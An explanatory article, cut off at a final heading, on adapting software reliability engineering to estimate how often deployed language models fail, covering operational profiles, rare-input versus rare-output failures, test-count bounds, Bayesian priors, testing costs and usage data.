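# Estimating how often deployed language models fail: reliability engineering methods for rare failures

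## What does a failure rate mean for a model that samples its outputs?

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, picking each fragment at random from a weighted list of candidates. The same question can therefore get a good answer in testing and a bad one in use. Software reliability engineering estimates how often programs fail in service, and its basic quantity is the probability of failure per use. Even very small probabilities matter at the scale of current deployments. At 100 million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million chance of failure per conversation produces about 100 failures a day. A team that tested 10,000 representative conversations before release would have had a 99% chance of seeing no failures.

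### Demands, failures and profiles

A demand is one unit of use that counts as a trial: a prompt, a task or a whole conversation. A failure is an outcome that breaks a requirement stated in advance. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an outcome was a failure (software testers call it an oracle). These choices affect the estimated failure rate. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant for billing disputes. One demand is a conversation that opens with a new dispute and ends with an answer, a handover to staff, a customer who gives up, or a limit on turns. Evaluators have to decide before testing whether a handover counts as a failure. In Zhao's example, the failures that count might include materially wrong billing advice, disclosure of private account details and a false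 report that the dispute is resolved, all of which would rank well above an awkward phrase.

The service version is the exact configuration being assessed: the model's weights, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the sampling settings, the tools, the filters, and the routing that sends requests to one model or another. If any of these changes, earlier evidence may no longer apply.

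Last comes the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that arise in actual use. Write P(x) for the probability of input x under that profile. Write q(x) for the per-prompt failure probability, the chance that the model fails on x when it samples an answer. The failure probability p is then the average of q, weighted by use:

p = Σₓ P(x) q(x)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the demands on a bank's assistant are balance queries, which never fail. Another 9.9% are disputes, which fail once in 10,000 times, and 0.1% are foreign-currency refunds, which fail once in 100. Disputes and refunds each contribute about 0.00001 to p, so p is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from 0.1% of the traffic. A second bank uses the same version of the service but has many customers abroad, so refunds make up 5% of its demands and balance queries make up correspondingly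 less. Its p is about 26 times higher.

That dependence on use is Zhao's main argument. A model has a separate reliability for each population of users, with their own mix of demands and their own requirements, so a ranking cannot report a single reliability for the model. Zhao proposes that a reliability claim specify the users, the service version, the unit of use, the failures that count and the strength of the evidence. The strength is expressed through an upper bound, a value that the failure probability does not exceed, at a stated confidence and under stated assumptions. In the billing example, the acceptance rule requires a 95% upper bound below 2.5%. A test that yields an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9% does not meet the rule, even though the estimate is below 2.5%. Zhao presents the procedure as a research agenda, and nobody has yet validated all of it on a live service.

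A provider may still want one figure for all its users, and the formula gives one. But the failure rates of individual users can differ widely from it. An overall p of one in a million is consistent with a service that fails once in 100 conversations for one user in 10,000 and never fails for the rest.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

The formula is older than language models. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, write the same sum with a label in place of q(x) that is 1 if the program fails on that input and 0 if it succeeds. They assume that a repeated input always gives the same result, so all the chance in p comes from not knowing which input users will send next. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise holds that a program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until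 somebody removes the fault. He adds in a footnote that real failures are often hard to reproduce, because they depend on conditions such as what else the computer was doing.

*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for the European Space Agency's suppliers, defines an "input" to include everything that affects the result, so that the same input always produces the same output. A language model fits this definition if the random numbers used in sampling count as part of the input. For a visible prompt x, q(x) is then the proportion of random draws that end in failure, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. The older theory still applies, but the tester now sees only part of the input.

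Two models can have the same failure rate p, say 1 in 10,000, and behave quite differently. The rare-input model always fails on a set of prompts that makes up one ten-thousandth of use, and never fails on other prompts. The rare-output model fails on average once in 10,000 samples, whatever the prompt.

| What happens | Rare-input model | Rare-output model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in a test of 10,000 random prompts, one sample each | 63% | 63% |
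| At least one failure in a test of 100 random prompts, 100 samples each | 1% | 63% |
| Failures on a prompt that failed at all in the 100-sample test | 100 of 100 | almost always 1 of 100 |
| The first answer and one retry both fail | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| At least one failure in 100 attempts at one random prompt | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |

With one sample per prompt, the two models give the same distribution of results, so no amount of such testing can distinguish them. Repeated sampling of each prompt can, but it is a poor way to find the rare-input model's failures. Both designs in the table use 10,000 samples and produce one failure on average, but for the rare-input model, testing 100 prompts with 100 samples each usually produces no failures and occasionally produces 100.

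Whether a retry helps the user also depends on which kind of failure the model has. At 100 million conversations a day, each model gives 10,000 bad first answers. If all of those users notice the failure and ask again, the rare-output model fails about one of them a second time, while the rare-input model fails all 10,000. In general, the chance of two failures on the same prompt equals p² plus the variance of q across prompts, provided the two samples are independent once the prompt is fixed. Running each test prompt twice and counting double failures therefore measures, in principle, how concentrated the failures are.

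Retries help only when someone discards a bad answer before it does harm. If a single bad answer can do damage, as when an automated process runs the same prompt all day, the rare-output model is worse, because its chance of failing at least once on a given prompt rises to about 1% over 100 attempts. It is also harder to repair, because a developer who reruns the failing prompt after an attempted fix will almost certainly see it pass, whether or not the fix worked.

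Real models fall somewhere between these two. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) held the prompts and sampling settings fixed and found failure rates above zero in every configuration it sampled. It also notes that one sample of one prompt can only show a rate of 0 or 1, whatever q is. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran small open models many times on the prompts of AIRBench, a safety benchmark. For Google's Gemma 3n E4B, taking more samples per prompt raised the number of prompts with at least one observed failure from 84 to 290, while the proportion of unsafe responses stayed at 0.63%. A pure rare-input model could not produce that rise, because its bad prompts fail at the first attempt. The failures were also unevenly spread across prompts. If each of the 5,694 prompts had carried the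 same 0.63% risk, five samples of each should have exposed about 177 of them, but they exposed only 84. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, 790 of the 4,923 prompts that had no failures in their first five samples, or 16%, failed later.

Some failures are close to the rare-input end. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated maths problems from templates by changing the names, places and numbers in them. Among the failures, names and places were spread about evenly, but certain numerical parameters were strongly concentrated at a few values. A model can also perform differently on inputs that look equivalent to a person. Zhao cites a finding that the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open model, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

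Whether a failure rate measured on one group of users applies to another depends on the mixture of rare-output and rare-input failures. A pure rare-output model has the same failure rate p for all users. For a rare-input model, p depends entirely on which prompts users send, so a new group of users who often send the prompts that cause failures can quickly multiply the rate.

### Per output, per conversation, per hour

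A failure probability p describes a single demand, but many decisions depend on a run of demands. The useful quantity is then n-demand reliability, the probability that the next n demands all pass without failure. Frankl and colleagues give it as (1 − p)ⁿ for independent demands from the operational profile. If p is one in a million, a person who has 1,000 conversations a year has a 99.9% chance of a year without failure. For the provider of the same service, with 100 million conversations a day, the chance of a single day without failure is about e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model's reliability in this form, over a specified number of future tasks, and criticises earlier statistical work on model evaluation for stopping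 at the failure probability.

The formula needs the true value of p, but an assessor only has evidence about it. A prediction for the next n demands therefore has to average over all the values that p might have, including the high ones. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) warn against treating p as one in 1,000 when one is 99% confident that it is below that value. The remaining 1% of probability covers every value from one in 1,000 up to certain failure, and the bound alone gives no information about where in that range p might lie.

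A failure rate also depends on whether it counts outputs or conversations. Suppose that one output in a million fails and that every conversation contains 20 outputs. A service with 100 million conversations a day then produces 2,000 failed outputs. If they all fall in different conversations, 2,000 conversations fail. If all 20 outputs fail in each affected conversation, only 100 conversations fail. The rate per conversation therefore can't be calculated from the rate per output alone. Estimating it requires judging whole conversations or using a defensible model of how failures cluster within them.

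A failure rate per hour depends on traffic as well as on the model. At this volume, one failure in a million conversations comes to about four failures an hour, and doubling the traffic would make it eight without any change in the model. Older engineering fields choose the unit to suit the system. Littlewood contrasts the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, with flight-control software, where the requirement might be a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Protection software acts only when something else has gone wrong, so its designers count demands, whereas flight control runs continuously and is measured in hours. Strigini and Littlewood recommend whichever measure of exposure keeps the failure rate roughly constant. For a chat service, that will usually be a count of tasks or conversations. Hours or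 completed assignments are easier to justify for an agent that works unattended for days.

A demand can also be a sequence of inputs. For the nuclear system, it was a sequence of sensor readings, and the system succeeded if it shut the reactor down and then kept it in a safe state. A conversation with many turns is the same kind of demand.

### Testing to find faults and testing to accept

Fault-finding testing uses inputs that look likely to break the system, so that developers can find failures and fix their causes. Acceptance testing runs the system on demands representative of use, to support a claim about the failure probability. Frankl and colleagues call these debug testing and operational testing. The results are not interchangeable because, in their notation, a fault-finding tester draws inputs from some distribution V other than P, so the proportion of tests that fail estimates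 Σₓ V(x) q(x), which has no necessary relation to p. If a team of hired attackers gets forbidden answers in 30 of 1,000 attempts, the 3% is the failure rate on the attackers' prompts. A developer can learn a good deal from this result about what to repair, but almost nothing about how often ordinary users will meet the problem.

Fault-finding is still needed when failures are very rare in use, because acceptance tests then almost never trigger one and so leave developers nothing to fix. Frankl and colleagues conclude that fault-finding is then the only hope of further improvement, but that it cannot demonstrate the improvement it achieves. It may even remove failures that users would never have met.

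E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products is the standard evidence on that last point. Adams sorted faults by how often each would cause a failure, and in every product about a third of the faults would each do so roughly once in 5,000 years of use. In the table that Littlewood reprints, these 5,000-year faults made up 34.2% of the first product's faults, and 1.9% belonged to the two most active classes, whose faults each caused a failure at least once every five years. Weighting each class by its failure rate shows that the 5,000-year faults caused less than 1% of all failures, while the 1.9% caused about two thirds. Zhao similarly calculates that removing 100 of the 5,000-year faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one five-year fault prevents 0.2.

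Counting the bugs found or fixed therefore doesn't give a failure rate. The count is also poorly defined, because, as Frankl and colleagues observe, a fault is defined by the change that repairs it, and two competent programmers may fix the same failures with one change or with three. Scale slightly complicates Adams's lesson. A fault that causes an average of one failure per 5,000 years of use will cause about one a year across 5,000 machines in constant use, so the vendor will see a fault that is negligible to each user.

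Benchmark scores fall short for a related reason. Benchmark designers choose tasks, often hard ones, to compare models, and weight them equally or by their own rule, not by how often users need each task. Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension set and 55.2% on another. If nine tenths of a user's demands resemble the easier set, simple weighting gives a failure probability of about 13%; if nine tenths resemble the harder one, it gives about 41%. Zhao allows benchmark results to support a reliability claim if their sampling matches the intended use or somebody can justify the link between the two. Finding out what people actually ask is a separate and hard problem.

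### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability concerns all failures to meet the stated requirements, while safety concerns only those that cause intolerable harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a system may fail constantly without causing harm, or fail rarely but catastrophically. For statistical purposes, Strigini and Littlewood treat safety as reliability with respect to a particular class of failures. Reliability methods can therefore estimate how often a model produces harmful outputs if "failure" is defined as a harmful output. Estimating how much harm follows requires a separate analysis.

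Security differs more, because attackers choose their inputs, so P(x) no longer describes the inputs the model receives. An attacker who knows a bad prompt for the rare-input model can make it fail every time, while an attacker targeting the rare-output model needs about 10,000 tries to get a failure.

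## How many tests does a bound on a rare failure need?

A test without failures can't show that the failure probability is zero. If a service fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 representative conversations has a 37% chance of finding no failures. If it fails in 3 in 10,000, the chance is 5%. An assessor who sees no failures therefore has fairly good grounds to reject rates above 3 in 10,000, but none to reject a rate of 1 in 10,000.

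The general calculation takes one line. Setting the n-demand reliability, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Turned round, n demands without failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A different confidence level changes only the 3. It becomes 4.6 at 99% and 0.7 at 50%, a level that the car industry sometimes uses for components, according to Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*.

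The 95% means that if the true p were above the bound, a result this good would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of lying below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

If k failures occur in n tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is the value at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance under the binomial distribution. For rare failures, the Poisson approximation is very close and gives upper bounds of about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, compared with 3/n after none.

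| 95% upper bound on p | Demands needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47 million | 63 million |

For the team with 10,000 test conversations, the bound is 3 in 10,000 after no failures, 4.7 after one and 6.3 after two. Even if the test found no failures, a service with 100 million daily conversations could still fail 30,000 times a day.

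### What the calculation assumes

The probability of seeing no failures in n demands is (1 − p)^n only if the demands are independent draws from the operational profile. Sampling 100 responses to each of 100 prompts does not give 10,000 independent trials, and conversations that share a user or a retrieved document can carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a new session, with no memory of earlier tasks.

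The calculation also uses a single failure probability, p, so the service version must stay fixed during both the test and the deployment that the bound describes. A count of zero must also mean that no failures occurred. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) requires a perfect judge, one that reports a failure if and only if there was one. If any of these conditions is false, the true failure probability can be well above the calculated bound.

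### Accepting or rejecting a service

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest demands to establish a given bound, but it rejects many good services. Suppose the required bound is p₀ and a service's true failure probability is p₀/10. The service has a 74% chance of completing 3/p₀ demands without failure. To have a 95% chance, its failure probability would need to be about p₀/60. A test that allows two failures in 6.3/p₀ demands needs about twice as many demands, but a service with a failure probability of p₀/10 passes it 97% of the time.

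Testers have to choose how many failures to allow before the test starts. If they plan to allow none but, after seeing one, extend the test from 3/p₀ to 4.7/p₀ demands and allow one, a service with a failure rate of exactly p₀ passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Zhao's billing assistant is an example with a more ordinary failure rate, estimated at 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, against a limit of 2.5%. The operator should not accept the service because the upper bound exceeds the limit, but the test has not shown that the true rate does. Zhao's illustrative numbers come without a sample size, but 12 failures in 667 conversations would produce them.

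More testing might change the decision. If the observed failure rate stayed at 1.8%, the bound would drop just below 2.5% after 1,444 conversations, with 26 failures. But a service with a true failure rate of 1.8% has only slightly more than a 50% chance of 26 or fewer failures in a test of that size. For a 90% chance of acceptance, the operator would need about 3,700 conversations. A test of the same requirement that allows no failures needs only 119 conversations, but this service would pass it just 11% of the time.

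### From a bound to a prediction

Bayesian statistics gives p a probability distribution, called the prior, before any testing. The usual choice here is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The parameters a and b act roughly like counts of failures and successes that the assessor has already seen. After r failures in n demands, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

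Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, Littlewood and Wright find that 99% confidence in a bound of one in 1,000 requires 4,602 demands without failure. The classical calculation gives 4,603, and the two differ by exactly one demand however many failures occur. The Bayesian result is a probability statement about p itself. It depends only on the total numbers of demands and failures, so extending a test after a failure does not distort it.

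It also yields a prediction. Averaging (1 − p)ᵐ over the posterior after n demands without failure gives

P(next m demands all pass) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m = n, this probability is almost exactly one half. A team that has seen 10,000 conversations without failure should expect only an even chance of no failures in the next 10,000, because failure rates near one in 10,000 are still quite plausible. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same result for hours of operation. The figure depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative with a = b = ½ that puts more weight on very small values of p, gives 71%.

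Predicting a long run without failures therefore takes many more tests than bounding p. With a uniform prior, a 95% chance that the next m demands all pass takes about 19m test demands without a failure. That is 19,000 to cover one year for a person who has 1,000 conversations a year, and 1.9 billion to cover one day of a service with 100 million conversations a day.

### Testing again after a fix

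In many settings a failure during acceptance testing leads to a repair. Littlewood and Wright studied nuclear protection software, where the regulator would not accept a program with a known fault, regardless of its estimated failure rate. One proposal was to fix the fault, treat the program as new and require it to pass the same test again. This looks cautious, because the program gets no credit for the demands it handled correctly before the failure.

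Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test after a failure is not always cautious. An early failure is evidence that the software is poor or the problem is difficult, and restarting discards that evidence. Repeating the test also gives an unreliable program more chances to pass. Even without repairs, a program that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass the 4,602-demand test about once in 100 attempts.

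Their alternative keeps a running total of demands, including those before a failure. To support the same claim, the program needs 4,602 demands in all if none fails, 6,635 with one failure, 8,402 with two and 10,041 with three. If the only failure comes on the 1,000th demand, the repaired program has to pass another 5,635, which is more than the 4,602 in the original test. If it comes on the last demand of the original test, another 2,033 are enough. The two policies require the same number of further demands when the failure comes on demand 2,033.

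The running total includes no credit for the repair, but it also doesn't account for the possibility that the repair made failures more likely. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge this problem, which is probably worse for language models because retraining a model on a failed case, or adding a line to its system prompt, can change its answers to unrelated prompts. The earlier demands then tested a different version of the service, and anyone who counts them has to justify doing so.

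### The argument against testing for ultra-high reliability

In 1993 two papers argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the reliability required of the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would run for 114 years before one failed. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

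Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from the even-chance result. An assessor with no prior opinion must observe 10⁹ hours without failure to conclude that the system has an even chance of running another 10⁹ hours without failure. A strong prior opinion can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. In one of their examples, the test lasts only 1,000 hours and the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million. The assessor can conclude that the system meets this requirement only by believing before the test that the chance was already about 46%.

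They also doubted that other evidence could justify such strong opinions. If all eight products of a development process have succeeded, an assessor who began with no opinion should still give a 10% chance that the ninth will fall short, even if it is the same kind of product. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may differ from the system in use. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the rest of the system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time took this approach by not allowing claims of a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

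The same problem arises in testing self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars have a rate no higher than this. This is the rule of three applied to miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would require about 96 deaths and so 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to test for them.

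How long these tests take depends heavily on how many copies can run at once. Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars would cover the required distance in six weeks. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 16 days. They set this case aside because flight control handles ten or more inputs a second, and because checking each answer also takes time.

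Language models are much closer to the exception, because a provider can run thousands of test conversations in parallel, and a conversation that would take a person 20 minutes may take computers one minute. The 1993 argument still applies to the number of demands, since running them in parallel doesn't reduce how many are needed, but for chat services the obstacle is the cost of the tests rather than the time they take.

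### What prior evidence can add

Most assessors start with some opinion, and a uniform prior ignores what they know about how a system was built. But nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a very small failure probability, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore use a set of priors and report the range of answers. Conservative Bayesian inference goes further. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method finds the prior that gives the worst answer among all those consistent with them.

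In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert says only that they are 99% confident that p is below 5 in 10,000. Before any test, the worst prior puts 99% of the probability at exactly 5 in 10,000 and the other 1% at certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the expert's 1% of doubt. A few successful demands rule out the worst possibilities, so the chance of failure falls to 8.5 in 10,000 after ten demands without failure and to 5.7 in 10,000 after 50. It can never fall below 5 in 10,000, because the expert has given no reason to believe that p is lower than that.

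Fifty demands without failure, taken alone, support a 95% bound of only 6%, so the result in this example comes almost entirely from the expert's opinion. A belief that the system may have no faults would remove the floor. With a 50% prior chance of perfection and 1,000 demands without failure, the figure drops to 1.9 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues think experts can sometimes defend such a belief for a very simple program. It is hard to defend for a language model, because sampling can produce many different answers to any prompt.

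In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended the method to tests in which some failures occur and applied it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. The developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but testing has to show only that it is as safe as they are. An assessor who is 90% confident before road testing that the car meets the developer's goal needs 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

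The same arithmetic applies to any small failure probability. To bound p at one in a million, an assessor who is already 90% sure that it is below one in 100 million needs about 750,000 demands without failure instead of 3 million, a modest saving for such a strong belief. The belief can also increase the testing needed if a failure occurs. For a stricter claim, with one death during testing, Zhao and colleagues find that the same 90% prior requires 3.9 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. The death is strong evidence that the car missed its goal, and the worst-case prior places the remaining 10% of the probability just above the claimed rate.

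Zhao and colleagues also examine what happens when a new version replaces the tested one. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, all 69 million miles carry over. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the original version did. A developer who updates a model every few weeks can lose most of the benefit of earlier tests if the assessor has even a fairly small doubt about each update.

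Deciding how far to trust the prior takes judgement. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where costly safety assessments, made before operation, turned out to be badly wrong. For autonomous vehicles, Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, since nobody can yet prove that the machine-learning parts are correct. For a language model, it could likewise come from a simple, separate mechanism that can block the model's worst actions. Confidence based only on a developer's record with earlier models has much weaker support.

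### What a bound costs

Almost 20 years after making their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the numerical limit it implies depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. They reject a fixed figure, such as one in 10,000, and note that faster computers had already changed the limit.

A rough calculation shows what bounds might now be affordable for a chat service. Assume that a conversation uses 4,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which providers charge), that the average price is $2.50 per million tokens, and that an automated judge costs the same amount per conversation. Each trial then costs two cents. With no failures, a 95% bound of one in 10,000 costs $600, one in a million costs $60,000, and one in 10 million costs $600,000. A team that wants to allow for two failures would need about twice as much.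 A bound of one in a billion would cost $60 million, so even at these prices testing alone does not reach the levels that Butler and Finelli discussed.

Other kinds of use are far more expensive to test. If an agent's task costs $20 to run and judge, establishing a bound of one in 10,000 costs $600,000. Traffic also grows faster than most test budgets. To show with 95% confidence that a service averages less than one failure a day, a provider must test three days' worth of conversations without a failure. At 100 million conversations a day, that takes 300 million tests and costs $6 million.

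All of these figures depend on the cheap judge. If people reviewed the conversations at $5 each, the bound of one in a million would cost $15 million instead of $60,000. Littlewood and Strigini observed that in conventional software, too, once computers made very long tests practical, the main doubt moved from the number of tests to whether the test equipment and the judge could be trusted.

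## How can tests match the way people use the model?

The bounds in the previous section hold only for demands drawn from the operational profile. A provider that is allowed to reuse its own logs can get such demands by picking logged conversations at random, which gives the right proportions without anyone having to describe the demands. But a new product has no logs, an outside assessor may have no access to them, and one customer's staff may use a service quite differently from the average user. Even with full logs, a random sample may contain too few of the rare requests where a failure would be serious. In these cases, testers need an explicit profile, which lists the kinds of use and gives each a frequency.

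### Musa's procedure

John Musa worked out the standard method at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, starts from the customers and works down to the program in five steps:

1. The customer profile gives the share of use that comes from each type of organisation that buys the system.
2. The user profile divides each organisation's use among types of people, such as operators and administrators.
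3. The system-mode profile divides that use among the conditions in which the system runs, such as normal traffic, overload or maintenance.
4. The functional profile lists the tasks that people want done in each mode, with their frequencies.
5. The operational profile translates those tasks into the operations that the finished program carries out.

Multiplying the frequencies down the list gives the overall frequency of a specific use. Suppose hospitals account for 30% of a telephone system's use, nurses for half of that use, and emergency calls for 2% of the nurses' use. Emergency calls by hospital nurses then make up 0.3% of all use.

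Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, teaches a shorter version, also based on Musa's work, with a call-forwarding service as the example. The team first lists everyone and everything that can start an operation, which here includes subscribers, administrators, the telephone network and the service itself, which runs audits. For a language model, the list might include other AI agents. The team then lists the operations that each of them starts and asks experts to check the list. It estimates how often each operation occurs and divides each rate by the total to get a probability. The rates can come from system logs, earlier releases or business data, or from expert guesses if none of these are available. A typical list has between 20 and several hundred operations and takes about half an hour of staff time per operation.

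Much of the original purpose was to direct developers' effort. In one of Williams's examples, operation A accounts for 90% of use and operation B for 10%. Each has ten faults, and developers have ten hours to fix them, at one fault per hour. Splitting the time equally leaves five faults in each operation, for a total of 5 when weighted by use. Splitting it nine to one leaves a weighted total of 1.8. Spending all ten hours on A would leave only 1.0, so the example supports fixing the most-used operation first rather than dividing the time in proportion to use. The exact proportions do matter for estimating a failure probability, because they are the weights P(x) in the formula for p.

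### Choosing categories for open-ended text

A conventional program has a finite set of operations. As a rough guide, Williams counts two operations as different if more than 100 lines of code separate them. A language model processes a billing question and a poem with the same weights, so the tester can't use code to separate operations and has to choose the categories instead. For the billing assistant, Zhao suggests distinguishing conversations by the customer's intent, language and circumstances, and by the documents the system retrieves.

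Dividing conversations by forty intents, ten languages, five kinds of customer and five retrieval conditions gives 10,000 combinations. A sample of 100,000 logged conversations would contain ten of each on average, and many combinations would not appear at all. Zhao recommends making the profile only as detailed as the claim requires and the evidence supports, and judging it by whether it helps predict failures in later use. A split is useful if the failure rate differs between its parts. For example, separating questions with an attached contract from those without one might help a lot, but separating questions about cats from questions about dogs probably wouldn't help.

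Once the categories exist, evaluators can estimate each one's weight by counting how often it appears in a random sample of logs. A count of 100 gives the weight to within about 20%. With a count of four, the 95% interval for the expected count runs from about one to ten. If a category never appears in n conversations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on its weight, just as it does for failures.

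A program also has to sort the logs, because at this scale there are too many for people to read. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 belongs to a category, and the classifier wrongly adds one in 1,000 of the others. The category will then contain about 100 false entries for each genuine one, so people have to check the flagged conversations before anyone can use the count. User complaints can't replace this count because, as Zhao points out, the feedback that services record is selective. Any count also describes past use, and people may use the model differently after release.

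Rare but serious uses need separate treatment. Williams advises running every operation at least once in testing unless it is both very rare and non-critical. One run may expose a gross fault, but it gives almost no information about the failure rate. Zhao would deliberately collect extra examples of rare, consequential demands, provided the analysis accounts for how they were chosen. A tester might search the logs for conversations about overdoses, use several thousand of them as tests, and use a separate random sample to estimate what share of all conversations are about overdoses.

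Privacy rules limit what testers can learn about how people use the model. A provider may delete logs after a fixed period, forbid staff to read them, or remove the identifiers that link conversations to users. Without identifiers, a tester can't tell whether 50 conversations about self-harm came from 50 people or from one. Zhao notes that sparse user groups and privacy restrictions can leave several reliability models consistent with the same data, in which case the tester may have to report a conservative bound or say that the evidence does not support the claim.

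### What published usage studies offer

Testers without logs can start from the usage data AI companies publish. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues regard OpenAI's report *How people use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) as the most comprehensive data on how groups of users use the service. In the report's automatically classified sample of conversations, practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up nearly 80%. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, uses language models to summarise and group conversations so that staff need not read them, and its developers applied it to a million conversations with Claude. A successor project, the Anthropic Economic Index, matches Claude conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. In its first edition, in early 2025, software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use.

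These figures give reasonable starting weights for broad categories and can reveal when a test set is badly out of proportion. They are much less useful for rare failures, because a broad category can mix very different risks. A request for an exercise plan and a question about a child's medicine could both count as practical guidance, though the second is far riskier. Clio also leaves out small groups of conversations to protect users' privacy, so the rare categories that testers most want to weight are the most likely to be missing. Each study also averages over one company's users, whereas the profile of a bank's assistant depends on the bank's customers. Outsiders can, however, define their own categories using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

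### Different wordings of the same request

Suppose that a tester has the right categories and the right weights, and writes one clear prompt for each. The estimate can still be wrong, because people word the same request in many ways and the model may handle some of them worse. Zhao adds a second distribution to the profile for this reason. Write P(d) for the frequency of request d, and K(x | d) for the proportion of people making that request who phrase it as input x. Then

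p = Σ_d P(d) Σₓ K(x | d) q(x)

where q(x) is still the per-prompt failure probability. To take invented numbers, suppose that 95% of customers who want to cancel a payment write in plain English, and the model fails them once in 100,000 times. The other 5% mix two languages, and the model fails them once in 1,000 times. The failure rate for the request is about 6 in 100,000, six times what a test with only plain English would find, and the mixed-language messages cause 84% of the failures.

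LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varies widely between prompt formats, as mentioned earlier, but how often this causes failures depends on which formats people use. Asking a language model to write 100 paraphrases of each prompt doesn't solve this problem, because we don't know how often people would use each paraphrase. The paraphrases may also be tidier than what customers type in a hurry, or change the request. Zhao warns that two prompts with similar embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, don't necessarily call for the same answer. Better evidence comes from the edits users make to their own prompts, natural variants in the logs, and asking people to put a task in their own words.

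Testers who draw raw prompts at random from logs already get the different wordings in the right proportions, so correcting for that variation would count it twice. When testers don't know how often each wording occurs, Zhao suggests considering a set of plausible distributions and taking the worst result.

### HIP-LLM

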